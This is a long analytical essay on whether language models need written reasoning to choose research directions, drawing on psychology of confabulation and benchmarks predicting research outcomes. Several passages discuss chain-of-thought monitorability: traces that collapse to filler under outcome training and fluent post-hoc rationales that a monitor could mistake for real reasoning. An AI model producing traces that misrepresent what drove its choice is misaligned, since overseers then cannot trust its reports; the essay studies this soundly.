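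The studies also compare groups, so they usually can't identify which individual explanations were false, but choice blindness experiments can. The method's inventors presented it in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which many people had cited but no research programme had carried on.

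*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes the original experiment. In it, 120 people looked at fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the face they found more attractive in each. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the fifteen trials he used a conjuring trick to hand over the face they had rejected, and most people went on to explain a choice they had not made. Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even when the researchers counted everything that came up in interviews afterwards.

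Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some participants cited features that only the substituted face had, which cannot have been the reasons for their original choice. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had really chosen, so the explanations occasionally reflected the real choice. The experiment shows that people can give fluent reasons for a decision they never made. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that ordinary explanations are false too, but the experiment doesn't prove this. Picking a face is a quick decision with nothing at stake, but *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that many participants in later experiments missed the manipulation even when researchers took attention and engagement into account.

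Giving reasons can also change the choice. In *Thinking too much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who had analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who had not. In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others rated every attribute of every course, and both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than a control group's. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons draws people's attention to poor criteria, which they then use, and that rating many attributes makes the options seem more alike.

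If something similar happens in a model, its trace could influence its choice but make it worse. A model might favour the better direction at first, write a paragraph about whichever considerations are easiest to put into words, and then follow the paragraph. A difference between a model's direct prediction and its choice after a trace would show that writing the trace affected the choice, but not which of the two was better. However, choosing between jams or courses is very different from choosing a research direction, and agreement with experts is only one standard of quality.

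Psychologists still disagree about how much of human judgment is unconscious. According to Dewey's review, *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, Newell and Shanks argue in their 2023 book *Open Minded* that much of the evidence for unconscious influences fails to replicate. Sher and Winkielman (2014), responding to an earlier article by Newell and Shanks, agreed that this evidence is only as good as the measures of what people are aware of, but thought the article had understated the evidence. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that people make up every explanation they give.

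### Thinking aloud

In the best-known reply to Nisbett and Wilson, *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon argued that people give inaccurate reports when an experimenter asks about something they never paid attention to, because they have no memory of it and have to infer an answer.

Ericsson and Simon assume that people can report what is in their short-term memory, which holds whatever they are attending to. Someone who thinks aloud while solving a problem says her thoughts as they come, translating any images into words. She doesn't have to look for information she wasn't already using, so speaking should leave the course of her thinking largely unchanged. But asking her for reasons can make her attend to things she would otherwise have ignored, which can alter the process itself. Wilson and Schooler's results fit that prediction. If she is asked later, she will also have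 forgotten many of her intermediate thoughts.

Thinking aloud is therefore more reliable than explaining afterwards, but it can leave out a great deal. Ericsson and Simon note that frequently repeated processes tend to become automatic, until few or no intermediate states are left to report. Experts reach this point through practice. A beginner at chess might talk through each threat, whereas a master might only be able to say that a certain move looks right. Even a complete and honest recording of an expert's thoughts could contain very little about why one option seemed better.

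A model's trace resembles thinking aloud in its timing, because the model writes it before the answer. Trehan and Chopra's instruction to think step by step and write down the thought process is also close to what psychologists tell their participants. But the trace's position doesn't determine whether it is thinking aloud or explaining a choice already made. If GPT-OSS 120B already strongly favoured the execution agent when it started its paragraph, the paragraph explained a choice, even though the letter came last. It would then have the same weakness as the shoppers' explanations, because the model would be writing what plausibly supports A rather than what had made it favour A.

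In one respect, a model's reasoning trace can be better evidence than a person's thinking aloud. People hold their intermediate results in memory whether or not they speak, and their words only describe those results. A model that needs its trace as working memory is more like someone doing long division on paper, because it uses the written steps to reach the answer. The trace loses this advantage when the model can make the judgment in one pass.

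### From people to models

The neonatal nurses show that experts can judge accurately before anyone has stated the reasons, so a good choice of research direction, by a person or a model, may not have come from an argument. But that doesn't mean models choose the way the nurses did. The nurses learned from infants whose condition soon became clear. A language model learns largely from text, and published papers mostly describe directions that researchers pursued and their reasons for pursuing them. From these papers, a model could learn which kinds of direction tend to succeed, or only how researchers justify a direction, in which case it would write convincing reasoning traces but choose badly.

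Models are also easier to test than people. A psychologist can ask someone to choose quickly, but can't be sure they didn't deliberate silently, and can't make them forget their first choice before asking again. A researcher can ask a language model for a direct prediction, then give it the same two directions in a new session and let it reason in writing before it answers.

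## Can a model pick the better research idea without writing any reasoning?

Trehan and Chopra's pairs had no known right answers, so nobody could check whether a model chose better with a paragraph of reasons or without one. Several groups have avoided this problem by taking ideas that researchers had already tested, hiding the results and asking a model which idea did better. They then compare the model's answer with the results.

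Luo and colleagues tested this in neuroscience in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024). Their benchmark, BrainBench, contains pairs of abstracts that share a background and method but report different findings, and only one abstract in each pair is real. Software measures the probability the model assigns to the words of each version and takes the more probable version as the model's choice. The model writes nothing, so there is no reasoning for a monitor to read. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues consider the task easy, noting that even Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, got more than 80% right after some extra training. A false finding may fit badly with the sentences around it, and a model could detect that without being able to judge which research is likely to work.

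### Choosing the better of two methods

Wen and colleagues built a harder test. Each item states a research goal and describes two methods of reaching it, such as two ways to "jailbreak" a chatbot (get it to ignore its safety training). The model must predict which method did better on more of a given set of benchmarks. The methods and results come from papers at AI conferences. To keep the comparisons fair, they paired methods only if the same paper had tested both, and they dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. Language models extracted the pairs, and sixteen students checked them against the original papers. Over four rounds of cross-checking, the share of labels the students found to be wrong fell from 11% to 2.5%.

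This produced 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. The training data of the main model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, ends on 1 June 2024. In every test pair, at least one of the methods came out after that date, so GPT-4.1 couldn't have read the result beforehand.

Both methods in a pair serve the same goal, so the test measures how well a model chooses a method more than how well it chooses a research direction. Trehan and Chopra's example is a choice between different goals, improving an execution agent or working on verification tasks. But the test still requires research taste, since the model must judge the methods before seeing any results.

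Without further training, GPT-4.1 scored 51.4% with help from a system that searched the literature for it. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which write long reasoning traces before they answer, did about as well or slightly better. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on the 6,000 training pairs to output only the label of the winning idea, without any reasoning. The fine-tuned model scored 77.0%.

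They also tried to teach the model to reason before answering. No collection of good reasoning traces exists for this task, so they had GPT-4.1 write several for each training pair, discarded those that ended in the wrong answer, and trained the model on one of the rest. Accuracy fell slightly, to 48.0% when they picked that trace at random and 47.8% when a language model picked it.

Wen and colleagues suspect that the traces were poor because GPT-4.1's accuracy was close to chance to begin with. If a model is guessing between two options, about half of its bad arguments will end in the right answer. A filter that checks only the answer will keep those arguments, and training on them teaches the model to write more like them.

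Another possible cause is that the model can copy its answer from the trace once the answer is already there, so practice on the answer teaches it almost nothing about research. A model trained on labels alone can improve only by finding something in the two descriptions that predicts the winner. Whichever explanation is right, the result is evidence against training on these particular traces, but it doesn't show that good reasoning would have failed.

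The model's knowledge also mattered. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model, improved only from 45.0% to 53.7% after training on the same labels. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the data contain no trivial shortcut that any model could learn.

### Visible evidence, unwritten judgment

GPT-4.1 did have help that a reader could inspect, from a system that searched for related papers before each prediction. The system wrote a query, retrieved fifteen papers, summarised them with the query in mind, discarded the irrelevant ones and decided whether to search again. It could use only papers from before June 2024. Since at least one of the two methods was new, it looked for work on similar methods or on the methods' components.

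How the system summarised the retrieved papers made a large difference. On 600 of the test pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% without retrieved papers, 38.8% with their abstracts, and 53.0% with summaries of the whole papers. The abstracts biased it towards older ideas, and the fuller summaries reduced that bias.

The 77.0% accuracy therefore reflects more than a single forward pass over two descriptions. Language models had already done part of the job in text, and some of the summaries may have contained arguments relevant to the choice. A monitor could read all of this to learn what evidence the model had, but not which piece of evidence decided the answer, because the model went from the evidence to the label without writing anything.

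### Experts on the same pairs

For comparison, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle language, to judge 45 difficult pairs of ideas from topics they knew. Five researchers judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it, and each gave a prediction and a written rationale.

The majority vote of the five experts was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), and the trained GPT-4.1 was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best researcher on each topic, chosen after the results were known, raises the experts' score to 60.0%. A difference of seven pairs is too small to show how far ahead the model is. But the specialists' majority vote did no better than a coin toss, even though they had to justify their predictions. This fits Kahneman and Klein's view that intuition needs plenty of quick feedback, which GPT-4.1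 got from 6,000 outcomes in one round of training.

Wen and colleagues also tested their system on ideas that had never been online. Another research team had collected 35 new ideas, about half from experts and half from an AI agent, and paid researchers to carry them out, who spent an average of 103 hours on each. This gave 33 usable comparisons between a new idea and a baseline. The system got 21 of them right (63.6%), which is encouraging but could easily be luck.

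It is harder to establish what the model bases its judgments on, because it gives no reasons. When Wen and colleagues added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, the model's accuracy barely changed. They also had a language model propose hundreds of features that the trained GPT-4.1 might favour, and kept 289 of them. For each feature, they compared GPT-4.1's accuracy on pairs where the feature pointed to the winner with its accuracy on the other pairs. The averages were 81.3% when the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it didn't. So the model relied somewhat on features of this kind, such as how closely an idea was tailored to a specific problem, but no single feature explained its success. This is roughly what we would expect if it were weighing many weak cues. Wen and colleagues say they can't rule out that some of the cues are spurious.

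### Scoring both orders

All these percentages for models are lower than they would be on an ordinary test with two options, because a pair counted as correct only if the model picked the winning idea both times it saw the pair. Wen and colleagues gave the model every pair once in each order, since models often favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second, as Trehan and Chopra found.

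Suppose *q* is the share of pairs in which a model picks the same idea in both orders, and *r* is the share of those picks that are right. Then

score = *q* × *r*.

The score expected by chance depends on how consistent the model is. A model that picks at random each time has *q* = 1/2 and *r* = 1/2, so it scores 25%. A model whose choices are fully consistent but unrelated to which idea is better has *q* = 1 and *r* = 1/2, so it scores 50%. A model that always picks the first option never picks the same idea twice, so it scores zero, although it would get 50% on an ordinary test.

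This complicates Wen and colleagues' explanation of why the traces failed. GPT-4.1's 51.4% is close to chance only if the model almost always picked the same idea in both orders. If it switched in a fifth of the pairs, it was right in 64% of the rest, and its traces may have been better than Wen and colleagues assumed.

The two numbers also give a model's ordinary accuracy. When a model switches ideas, it has picked the same position twice, and exactly one of those picks is right. Averaged over both orders, its accuracy is therefore

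*q* × *r* + (1 − *q*)/2.

### A small model with and without a trace

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) gives the fullest comparison of direct prediction with written reasoning. It pairs methods scored on the same benchmark, using data from PapersWithCode, a website that ranked methods on public benchmarks. The model's input is the benchmark's research goal and descriptions of the two methods, without scores or retrieved papers. There are 10,619 pairs for training and 869 for testing. The main model is Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on one good graphics card.

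One version of Qwen3-8B learned to give the label immediately, as GPT-4.1 had. Four other versions learned through outcome training to write reasoning first. For each pair, the model wrote several reasoning traces with answers, and the training made the higher-scoring outputs more likely. The score depended only on the answer and the format, not on the content of the reasoning. A correct answer earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3. The model could gain or lose up to one more point for the format, which required reasoning between two tags and a labeled answer.

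The four versions differ in how they started and which training algorithm they used. One was trained on rewards from the start. Two started by imitating 170 explanations, taken from published papers, of why one method had beaten another, and then one was trained with the reward algorithm DAPO and the other with Dr. GRPO. The fourth started by imitating traces from OpenAI's GPT-5 that had ended in the right answer.

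Mule and colleagues tested all of them on their own test set, on 705 newer pairs from fields other than NLP, such as speech synthesis, and on 1,750 pairs that Wen and colleagues supplied. The scores below are the percentage of pairs the model got right in both orders.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Own test set | Other fields | Pairs from Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no trace | 20.1 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
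| Untrained, with trace | 25.3 | 12.6 | 20.1 |
| Direct prediction | 77.1 | 45.7 | 63.4 |
| Rewards only | 72.7 | 46.0 | 65.9 |
| Paper explanations, then DAPO | 71.4 | 48.4 | 61.8 |
| Paper explanations, then Dr. GRPO | 71.4 | 49.1 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5 traces, then DAPO | 68.9 | 41.1 | 56.5 |

On the main test set, direct prediction beat every version that wrote a reasoning trace, by four to eight points. Most of its lead over the closest three came from consistency. Direct prediction picked the same idea whichever order the two ideas appeared in for 94% of pairs, compared with about 88% for those three. On the pairs where they were consistent, the three were right 81% to 83% of the time, and direct prediction was right 82% of the time. Mule and colleagues caution against comparing these accuracy figures directly, because each version was consistent on a different set of pairs.

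Ordinary accuracy avoids that problem. If every output contained a valid answer, the formula above gives an accuracy of 79.9% for direct prediction and between 77.2% and 78.9% for the three others. A model that writes a new trace for each order has more opportunities to change its answer, so it may lose points for inconsistency even if its judgment is nearly as good. Reasoning made these versions only slightly less accurate on this test set.

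The same calculation explains the untrained model's very low scores. The model had very little skill at the task. It was right about 56% of the time without a reasoning trace and 55% with one, and it often chose based on the order of the ideas rather than their content.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning, because the versions were also trained differently. The direct version was trained on the correct label for each pair, while the others had to learn it from rewards. Imitating traces had helped little before the reward stage. The version that copied the papers' explanations scored 37.5%, and the one that copied GPT-5's traces scored 25.5%, no better than the untrained model with a trace. A cleaner test would have one trained model judge every pair both with and without written reasoning.

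Some of the direct version's success may also come from crude cues such as a method's age. It scored 84.9% on pairs where the newer method had won, 69.7% where the older one had, and 65.4% where both came from the same year. The descriptions contain no dates, but a model can presumably guess a method's age from its components. It can do this without step-by-step reasoning, and the guess helps because newer methods tend to win. Qwen3-8B's training data may also include some of these results, and nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly when those data end. Mule and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain much, since the untrained model did so badly. Wen and colleagues' result for GPT-4.1 is less open to this concern because of their cut-off date.

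### Where writing seemed to help

Direct prediction lost its lead on unfamiliar material. In the other fields, the two versions that had learned from papers' explanations scored 48.4% and 49.1%, against 45.7% for direct prediction. On the pairs from Wen and colleagues, the rewards-only and Dr. GRPO versions scored 65.9% and 67.5%, against 63.4% for direct prediction. So a model that learns to write something before it answers may transfer better to new problems.

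The gains in other fields are weak evidence. All the versions did badly there, since a model that is consistent in about 80% of pairs would score 40% by guessing. More than half of the Dr. GRPO version's lead came from 51 pairs in which the leaderboard's ranking disagreed with the metric that decided the winner. Without those pairs, it scored 48.2% against 46.6%. Its four-point lead on Wen and colleagues' pairs is stronger evidence because that set is large. But the other two versions that wrote traces did worse than direct prediction on that set, one by seven points.

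Mule and colleagues also tested GPT-5, which they hadn't trained for the task, at different settings for how much it reasons before answering. On the main test set, it scored 57.7% with low effort, 59.6% with medium and 61.1% with high. Its scores in other fields rose from 42.8% to 46.0% between low and high effort. When the prompt included three solved examples, the rise on the main test set was smaller, from 57.9% to 60.4%. More reasoning appears to help a general model slightly, but all of these runs involved some reasoning, so they don't show how well GPT-5 would have done with none.

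### What outcome training did to the traces

The version trained on rewards alone wrote reasoning for most of its training. At about 23,000 steps, its outputs suddenly became much longer and its rewards fell sharply. The outputs then shrank to nine tokens, just enough to open and close the reasoning tags and give an answer, and the rewards returned to roughly their earlier level.

This is better evidence than a comparison between separately trained models, because it comes from one model before and after it stopped writing out its reasoning. By the time it stopped, the model could evidently choose about as well without the written reasoning. It would usually have made the same choice without a reasoning trace by then, although the traces may have affected its choices earlier in training.

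Mule and colleagues tried to prevent this by penalising responses of fewer than 600 characters. The model then filled the space by repeating three or four sentences. They print one of its traces, for a pair in which one method prunes a large model into a smaller one and the other adds specialised modules to an existing model. The trace starts sensibly, by noting that the question is which method will do better on a test of physical common sense. It then says again and again that the second method is the method with the specialised modules, and ends with the correct answer. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 72.7% belongs to this model or to the one that wrote nine tokens, but neither of them wrote an argument. (Repeating sentences isn't quite the same as answering at once, because each repeated token gives the model another forward pass.)

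The version trained on papers' explanations and with DAPO wrote a fluent paragraph about the same pair but picked the wrong idea. Its paragraph treated the second method as the large model that the first was pruned from, though nothing in the two descriptions supports this.

Both of the example traces that Mule and colleagues print for this version open with the words "The performance of idea_A is superior to idea_B because". The model named its choice within the first few tokens and spent the rest of the paragraph defending it. Mule and colleagues regard the traces as coherent and interpretable, but if those examples are typical, the model is predicting directly and adding an explanation afterwards, even though its official answer comes last. The training material may be responsible, because the 170 explanations came from papers written after the winning method was known, so the model was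 learning to write like someone who has seen the result.

During training with Dr. GRPO, the reasoning traces got shorter, until many contained only a superficial reason. One printed example is a single sentence that describes the two methods and asserts that the first has an advantage. In other cases, the model wrote that an idea was better because it was "more recent", although the prompt contained no dates. This explanation could still be accurate, since a method's apparent age may well have influenced the model.

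This version gave the thinnest coherent reasons of the four, but it had the highest scores of any version of Qwen3-8B in other fields and on Wen and colleagues' pairs. The version that had imitated GPT-5 wrote the traces that most resemble deliberation. In the printed example, it goes back and forth between the two ideas for several paragraphs before choosing one. It had the lowest scores of the five trained versions on all three test sets. Among these models, then, a more thorough-looking trace didn't indicate a better choice, but we can't conclude that deliberating made the model worse, because different starting material could explain part of the gap.

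Outcome training had removed most of the sentences' content but left them readable, though Korbak and colleagues had feared it might not. A monitor would easily notice the repetition and might notice the one-line excuses, but a fluent paragraph that begins with its conclusion is more likely to be mistaken for reasoning.

### Predicting which paper gets cited

Benchmarks measure whether a method worked, but they are little help in judging whether the question was worth asking, which is closer to choosing a research direction. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations instead. They paired papers from the same field and period, one with far more citations than the other, and trained models, which they call Scientific Judge, to pick the more cited paper using the titles, abstracts and publication dates.

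Citations are a flawed measure of a direction's value because they also reflect fashion and fame. In one of their checks on this, Tong and colleagues used pairs of papers that shared an author from the same computer science faculty, and the training still improved the models' accuracy.

Scientific Judge learned through outcome training on about 720,000 pairs. It wrote a reasoning trace and then an answer, and earned one point if the answer was right. Tong and colleagues also scored each pair in both orders. Training raised the accuracy of their largest Qwen3 model, with 30 billion parameters, from 69.7% to 82.7%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 reached 81.6% with reasoning and no special training. The Qwen3 model did equally well on papers from 2025, after its training period, rising from 71.7% to 83.1%. It also improved from 76.8% to 88.5% at predicting which of two conference submissions reviewers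 had rated higher.

Outcome training can produce a model that writes reasons and judges well, but that doesn't show that the reasons helped it judge. Neither the main results nor the appendices on training and evaluation include a version trained to answer directly, so there is nothing to compare with the 82.7%. Mule and colleagues' results suggest that such a version might have scored nearly as well, but they concern a different task and a smaller model.

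The scoring also matters when interpreting the small models' results. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 5.3% to 61.9% after training. Random guessing would score 25%, so the untrained model must have been picking mostly by position or failing to give a usable answer. Part of its improvement therefore came from learning to be consistent.

Tong and colleagues print part of one trace, in which a model compares a paper on an optimisation algorithm with a paper on generating training data. The model considers the publication dates, topics, practical relevance and likely pace of citations. It then picks the optimisation paper, giving as its reason that such algorithms stay useful for longer. Hardly any of these considerations depends on the one before, so a model could in principle weigh them all in one forward pass. Writing them out might still help by bringing up a relevant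 fact, but nothing in the form of the argument suggests that the model needed to do so.

### Choosing well without a trace

GPT-4.1 with retrieved evidence and Qwen3-8B without it can both pick the better of two methods about 77% of the time, under strict scoring, without writing any reasoning. Written reasoning is therefore not necessary for this kind of choice at this level of accuracy. If a model chooses this well and also gives reasons, a monitor can't infer from its success that it needed to write them. The monitor has to rely on what Korbak and colleagues call the model's propensity to write down what influenced it.

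That conclusion may not hold for the traces of frontier models. The direct predictors are specialist models trained on thousands of labelled outcomes, and a general model may lack their ability to judge without reasoning first. GPT-5 scored well below the trained Qwen3-8B on the main test set despite being far more capable overall, and it did slightly better when it reasoned for longer, so it may have been working out some of its choices in the text. Getting above 77% accuracy might also require a trace, if a model could get some of the remaining pairs right only by thinking through an experiment in stages. The experiments also don't cover open-ended choices, where the model has to generate the options itself.

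General models may still develop the way the specialists did. A developer who wants an AI system to choose research directions well could train it on how past projects turned out. Mule and colleagues' reward-only version learned to choose well under such training, then stopped giving reasons because the training didn't reward it for giving them.

GPT-5's average scores don't show how often its extra reasoning changed its choice. The reasoning may have changed the choice on only a few pairs, or it may have improved many choices and made nearly as many worse. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require testing individual traces.

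## Which parts of choosing a direction need several dependent steps?

Picking one of two written options is only the last step in choosing a research direction. Before that, someone has to notice that something needs explaining, think of ways to pursue it, and find out what resources each would need. Some of these earlier steps may need a chain of written reasoning even if the final pick doesn't.

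Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, split a task in two wherever AI might take over one part much earlier than the other. Because people disagree about tasks that need taste, it divided those especially finely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the same list and describes the first category, "Decide", as covering what to work on, what to continue and where to allocate resources. The list doesn't show which tasks depend on the result of another, so "Decide" needs breaking down further.

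### From an odd result to a commitment

In the project that GPT-OSS 120B and Claude Opus 4.5 disagreed about, the average reward rose during training while the highest reward stayed flat. To notice that this is odd, a model has to compare the two trends and have some expectation of how they should move together, which it could plausibly do in one forward pass. Finding out whether the oddity is real takes several steps, because someone has to rule out a bug, and each check depends on what the previous one found.

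Listing candidate directions takes few dependent steps. A list of ten ideas may run to several hundred tokens, but no idea depends on the others, except to avoid repetition. Ten copies of the model could each write one idea at the same time. The length of a reasoning trace is therefore a poor guide to how many dependent steps it contains.

A literature search takes several dependent steps. A model needs the results of its first query to choose a sensible second one, and it has to write out each query for the search engine. A monitor can therefore read the queries and results, no matter how much the model can do in one forward pass. The same is true of small experiments that the model runs before deciding. But a model may also skip the search because an idea already seems familiar, and then the text doesn't record what it remembered.

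Estimating the compute a project needs is arithmetic, such as multiplying the number of training runs by the hours per run and the number of chips in use. Feasibility can't be calculated this way because no formula gives the chance that an untested idea will work.

Working out what each result would imply probably needs the most dependent steps. Suppose a better execution agent can run complex ideas, but training still favours simple ones. The team would then have to change how it rewards ideas, so the value of improving the agent depends partly on how that later project would go. To take this into account, the model has to work backwards from the last stage it considers.

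Comparing two finished estimates takes a single step, and committing to an option takes a single token or command. If the model has no finished estimates, it has to compare the options by weighing many cues at once, the wide, shallow computation described earlier.

Doing all this in order takes a long series of steps, because the comparison depends on the estimates and the estimates depend on the search. A model can skip most of these steps, as the trained models in the previous section did when they went straight from two descriptions to a label.

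### An example with invented numbers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a serial procedure can depend on an estimate that no steps produced. A team has a budget of 12,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). Each attempt at direction A takes 3,000 GPU-hours and has a 30% chance of success, which would be worth 40 points to the team. Each attempt at direction B takes 6,000 GPU-hours and has a 20% chance of success, which would be worth 100 points. For simplicity, one failure doesn't make the next more likely, and the team stops at its first success.

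If *n* is the number of attempts the budget allows, *p* the chance that one attempt succeeds and *V* the value of success, then

expected value = *V* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ).

The budget allows four attempts at A or two at B. At least one attempt at A succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76, so the expected value is 0.76 × 40 ≈ 30.4 points. At least one attempt at B succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, which gives an expected value of 36 points, so the team should choose B.

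The model has to do this calculation in order, because it needs the number of attempts to work out the chance that they all fail, and needs that chance to work out the chance of at least one success. It then multiplies by the value and compares the totals. It can work on A and B in parallel, so the longest chain has only five steps. GPT-5.4 managed seven steps in one pass on Xu and colleagues' path-finding puzzle, but multiplying decimals is harder than following a link, so many models would still need to write out the calculation to get it right.

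The 20% is an input to the calculation, and the model may get it from a single unwritten judgment about how such projects usually go. The choice depends on this estimate, because B would be worth only 27.8 points at 15% and the team should then choose A. The two directions are equally good at about 16.6%. Few researchers could defend 20% against 15% for an idea that nobody has tried. A model might give 15% on one run and 20% on another if "15" and "20" are almost equally likely as its next token.

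The plan so far ignores what the team would do after a failure. It could try B once and, if that failed, spend the remaining 6,000 GPU-hours on two attempts at A. Two attempts at A are worth (1 − 0.7²) × 40 = 20.4 points, so this plan is worth

*p* × 100 + (1 − *p*) × 20.4.

The table compares it with trying B twice. Trying A four times is worth 30.4 points in every row.

| Estimated chance that an attempt at B succeeds | B twice | B once, then A twice | Best first attempt |
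|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.0 | 28.4 | A |
| 15% | 27.8 | 32.3 | B |
| 20% | 36.0 | 36.3 | B |
| 25% | 43.8 | 40.3 | B |

At 15%, a model that compared only the two simple plans would choose A, while one that planned a stage further and considered the fallback would start with B. So a model that reasons in steps can choose better than one that doesn't, even when both start from the same estimates.

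When the model works backwards one stage at a time, each further stage adds at least one multiplication and one addition, so a ten-stage plan would take more than twenty rounds. A realistic plan would take more, because a failed attempt should usually lower the estimate for the next one, and the model would have to revise its numbers after every imagined result. A current model is very unlikely to fit a plan this long into one pass, so a monitor could expect to find much of it in the trace.

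The unwritten estimate still matters in the longer plan. If it is 10%, the team should still start with A, because the fallback only lowers the threshold for choosing B from 16.6% to about 12.6%. A trace could therefore contain pages of necessary planning while its conclusion depends on a number the model produced in one or two forward passes. The preference could also determine the estimate, since a model that already favours B could easily justify it by writing 20%.

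Breaking the estimate into parts helps a reader check it, but each part is still a judgment. The model might write that B has a 70% chance of being buildable, a 60% chance of training stably if built, and a 45% chance of improving the best results if it trains stably, which gives about 19% overall. Lowering the last figure to 35% would give about 15%, so the model has replaced one unwritten judgment with three written ones. A reader can challenge each one separately, and the team's records may settle some of them. If five of the team's last ten attempts at a new training method were stable, 60% is not unreasonable.

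The values are judgments too. Some AI researchers distinguish strategic taste, which is skill at choosing what to aim for, from tactical taste, which is skill at choosing how to achieve it. The 20% is a tactical estimate, while the values of 100 points for success at B and 40 for success at A are strategic judgments. If the team valued success at B at 65 points rather than 100, it should start with A even at a 20% chance of success and with the fallback available. Experience can correct a tactical estimate when attempts succeed or fail, but people can still disagree about what a result is worth after they have seen it.

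### Stable preferences with an unknown source

Trehan and Chopra tested something closer to a strategic choice. Their 80 pairs came from 19 machine-learning papers published between December 2025 and February 2026, after the stated training cut-offs of the eight models. A language model reworded all the options in a standard style so that the writing wouldn't reveal which one the paper recommended.

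The models chose the authors' direction in both orders for 45.0% (Llama 4 Maverick) to 67.5% (Gemini 3 Pro) of pairs. They chose the other direction in both orders, which Trehan and Chopra call a stable divergence, for 15.0% (Gemini 3 Pro) to 36.2% (GPT-OSS 120B) of pairs. Random picking would give 25% for each outcome.

Of the 169 stable divergences, 73.4% persisted without the sentence that cast the model as a research assistant, 66.9% without the project's overall goal, and 80.5% with the question reworded. Most of the rest became dependent on the order of the options, and at most 7.1% switched to the authors' direction. The models also shared some of these preferences. At least four of the eight diverged on 24 of the 80 pairs, and all eight diverged on three.

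The study shows that models have stable preferences between research directions, but not where those preferences come from. A preference formed in a model's first pass could survive rewording just as well as an argument reconstructed each time. Agreement between models is ambiguous too, because they might have found the same good argument or learned similar preferences from similar text. Every version of the prompt told the model to think step by step, so there are no runs without a trace for comparison, and Trehan and Chopra did not evaluate whether the reasoning was sound.

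Trehan and Chopra also asked the models to predict which direction the original researchers would choose, instead of which one the project should pursue. This changed Opus 4.5's answer about the system that routes scientific tasks among AI agents. Opus had first used the 90% accuracy per step to argue that the project should make long tasks reliable. When predicting the researchers' choice, it picked better infrastructure and cited the 75% routing accuracy of the weakest component. It added that the results had not explicitly identified long tasks as a problem.

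The description included both percentages both times, and the excerpts that Trehan and Chopra print from the first answer don't explain why Opus built on the 90%. Such changes of answer were uncommon, occurring in 3 of Opus's 21 stable divergences and in 11 of 157 across the seven models tested.

GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro disagreed in a different way about a project that had found a cheaper method of adapting language models. Gemini favoured building the method into existing software to show that it was useful in practice. GPT-5.2 Pro dismissed that as engineering and preferred to test how well the method generalises. They largely agreed about what each direction would achieve but disagreed about how much that would be worth. More steps of reasoning about the project's results wouldn't necessarily have resolved that disagreement.

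People disagreed as well. In a pilot with ten participants, most with a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 61.1% of 95 choices matched the authors' recommendation. Each participant saw a pair in only one order, so this figure isn't comparable with the models' scores.

### Finding a direction and making it concrete

*IdeaTaste* tests models that have to come up with the research themselves. AI agents running on six models searched the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. Each agent had 20 steps to plan, search and revise. The benchmark compares how closely the proposals match papers that human researchers published in the same areas in 2026 with how closely those papers match one another. On average, the proposals reached about 26% of this human level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas.

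The agents did better on broad directions. In the field of automated research, agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash that could see one another's proposals covered most of the tasks people worked on and most of the methods people used. But they covered only about half of the human combinations of task and method, and even this coverage hardly improved how well their ideas matched the human ones.

For DeepSeek's agents, the gap with human papers was widest on the concrete parts of an idea. In machine learning systems research, these agents, each given a broad topic, matched 1.8% of human papers on the problem, 0.1% on the approach and 0.04% on the research plan. Human papers matched one another on 28.3% of problems, 4.0% of approaches and 7.2% of plans, so some of the decline is natural, because approaches are more specific than problems. But the agents' match rate also fell relative to the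 human level, from about 6% of it on problems to under 1% on plans. Llama 4 Scout stayed at roughly a third of the human level throughout.

Dependent steps seem most likely to matter in making a direction concrete. The approach has to suit the problem and the research plan has to test the approach, so an early change affects everything after it. But this stage also involves more choices between options. For example, one human paper and one AI proposal both addressed models that keep some components in slow storage and lose time fetching them. The human researchers retrained the model to reuse recently fetched components, whereas the AI proposal was to leave the model unchanged and predict which components it would need next. A researcher could compare the two by working out how much time and computation each would take, or could simply find one more promising.

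Matching what people published is an imperfect standard. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings from expert reviewers. The reviewers read 192 documents without knowing which were AI proposals. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated the proposals almost as highly as the human papers for presentation (58 against 63) but much lower for expected success (50 against 71). So a model can write a proposal that reads almost as well as a published paper without judging well what would work.

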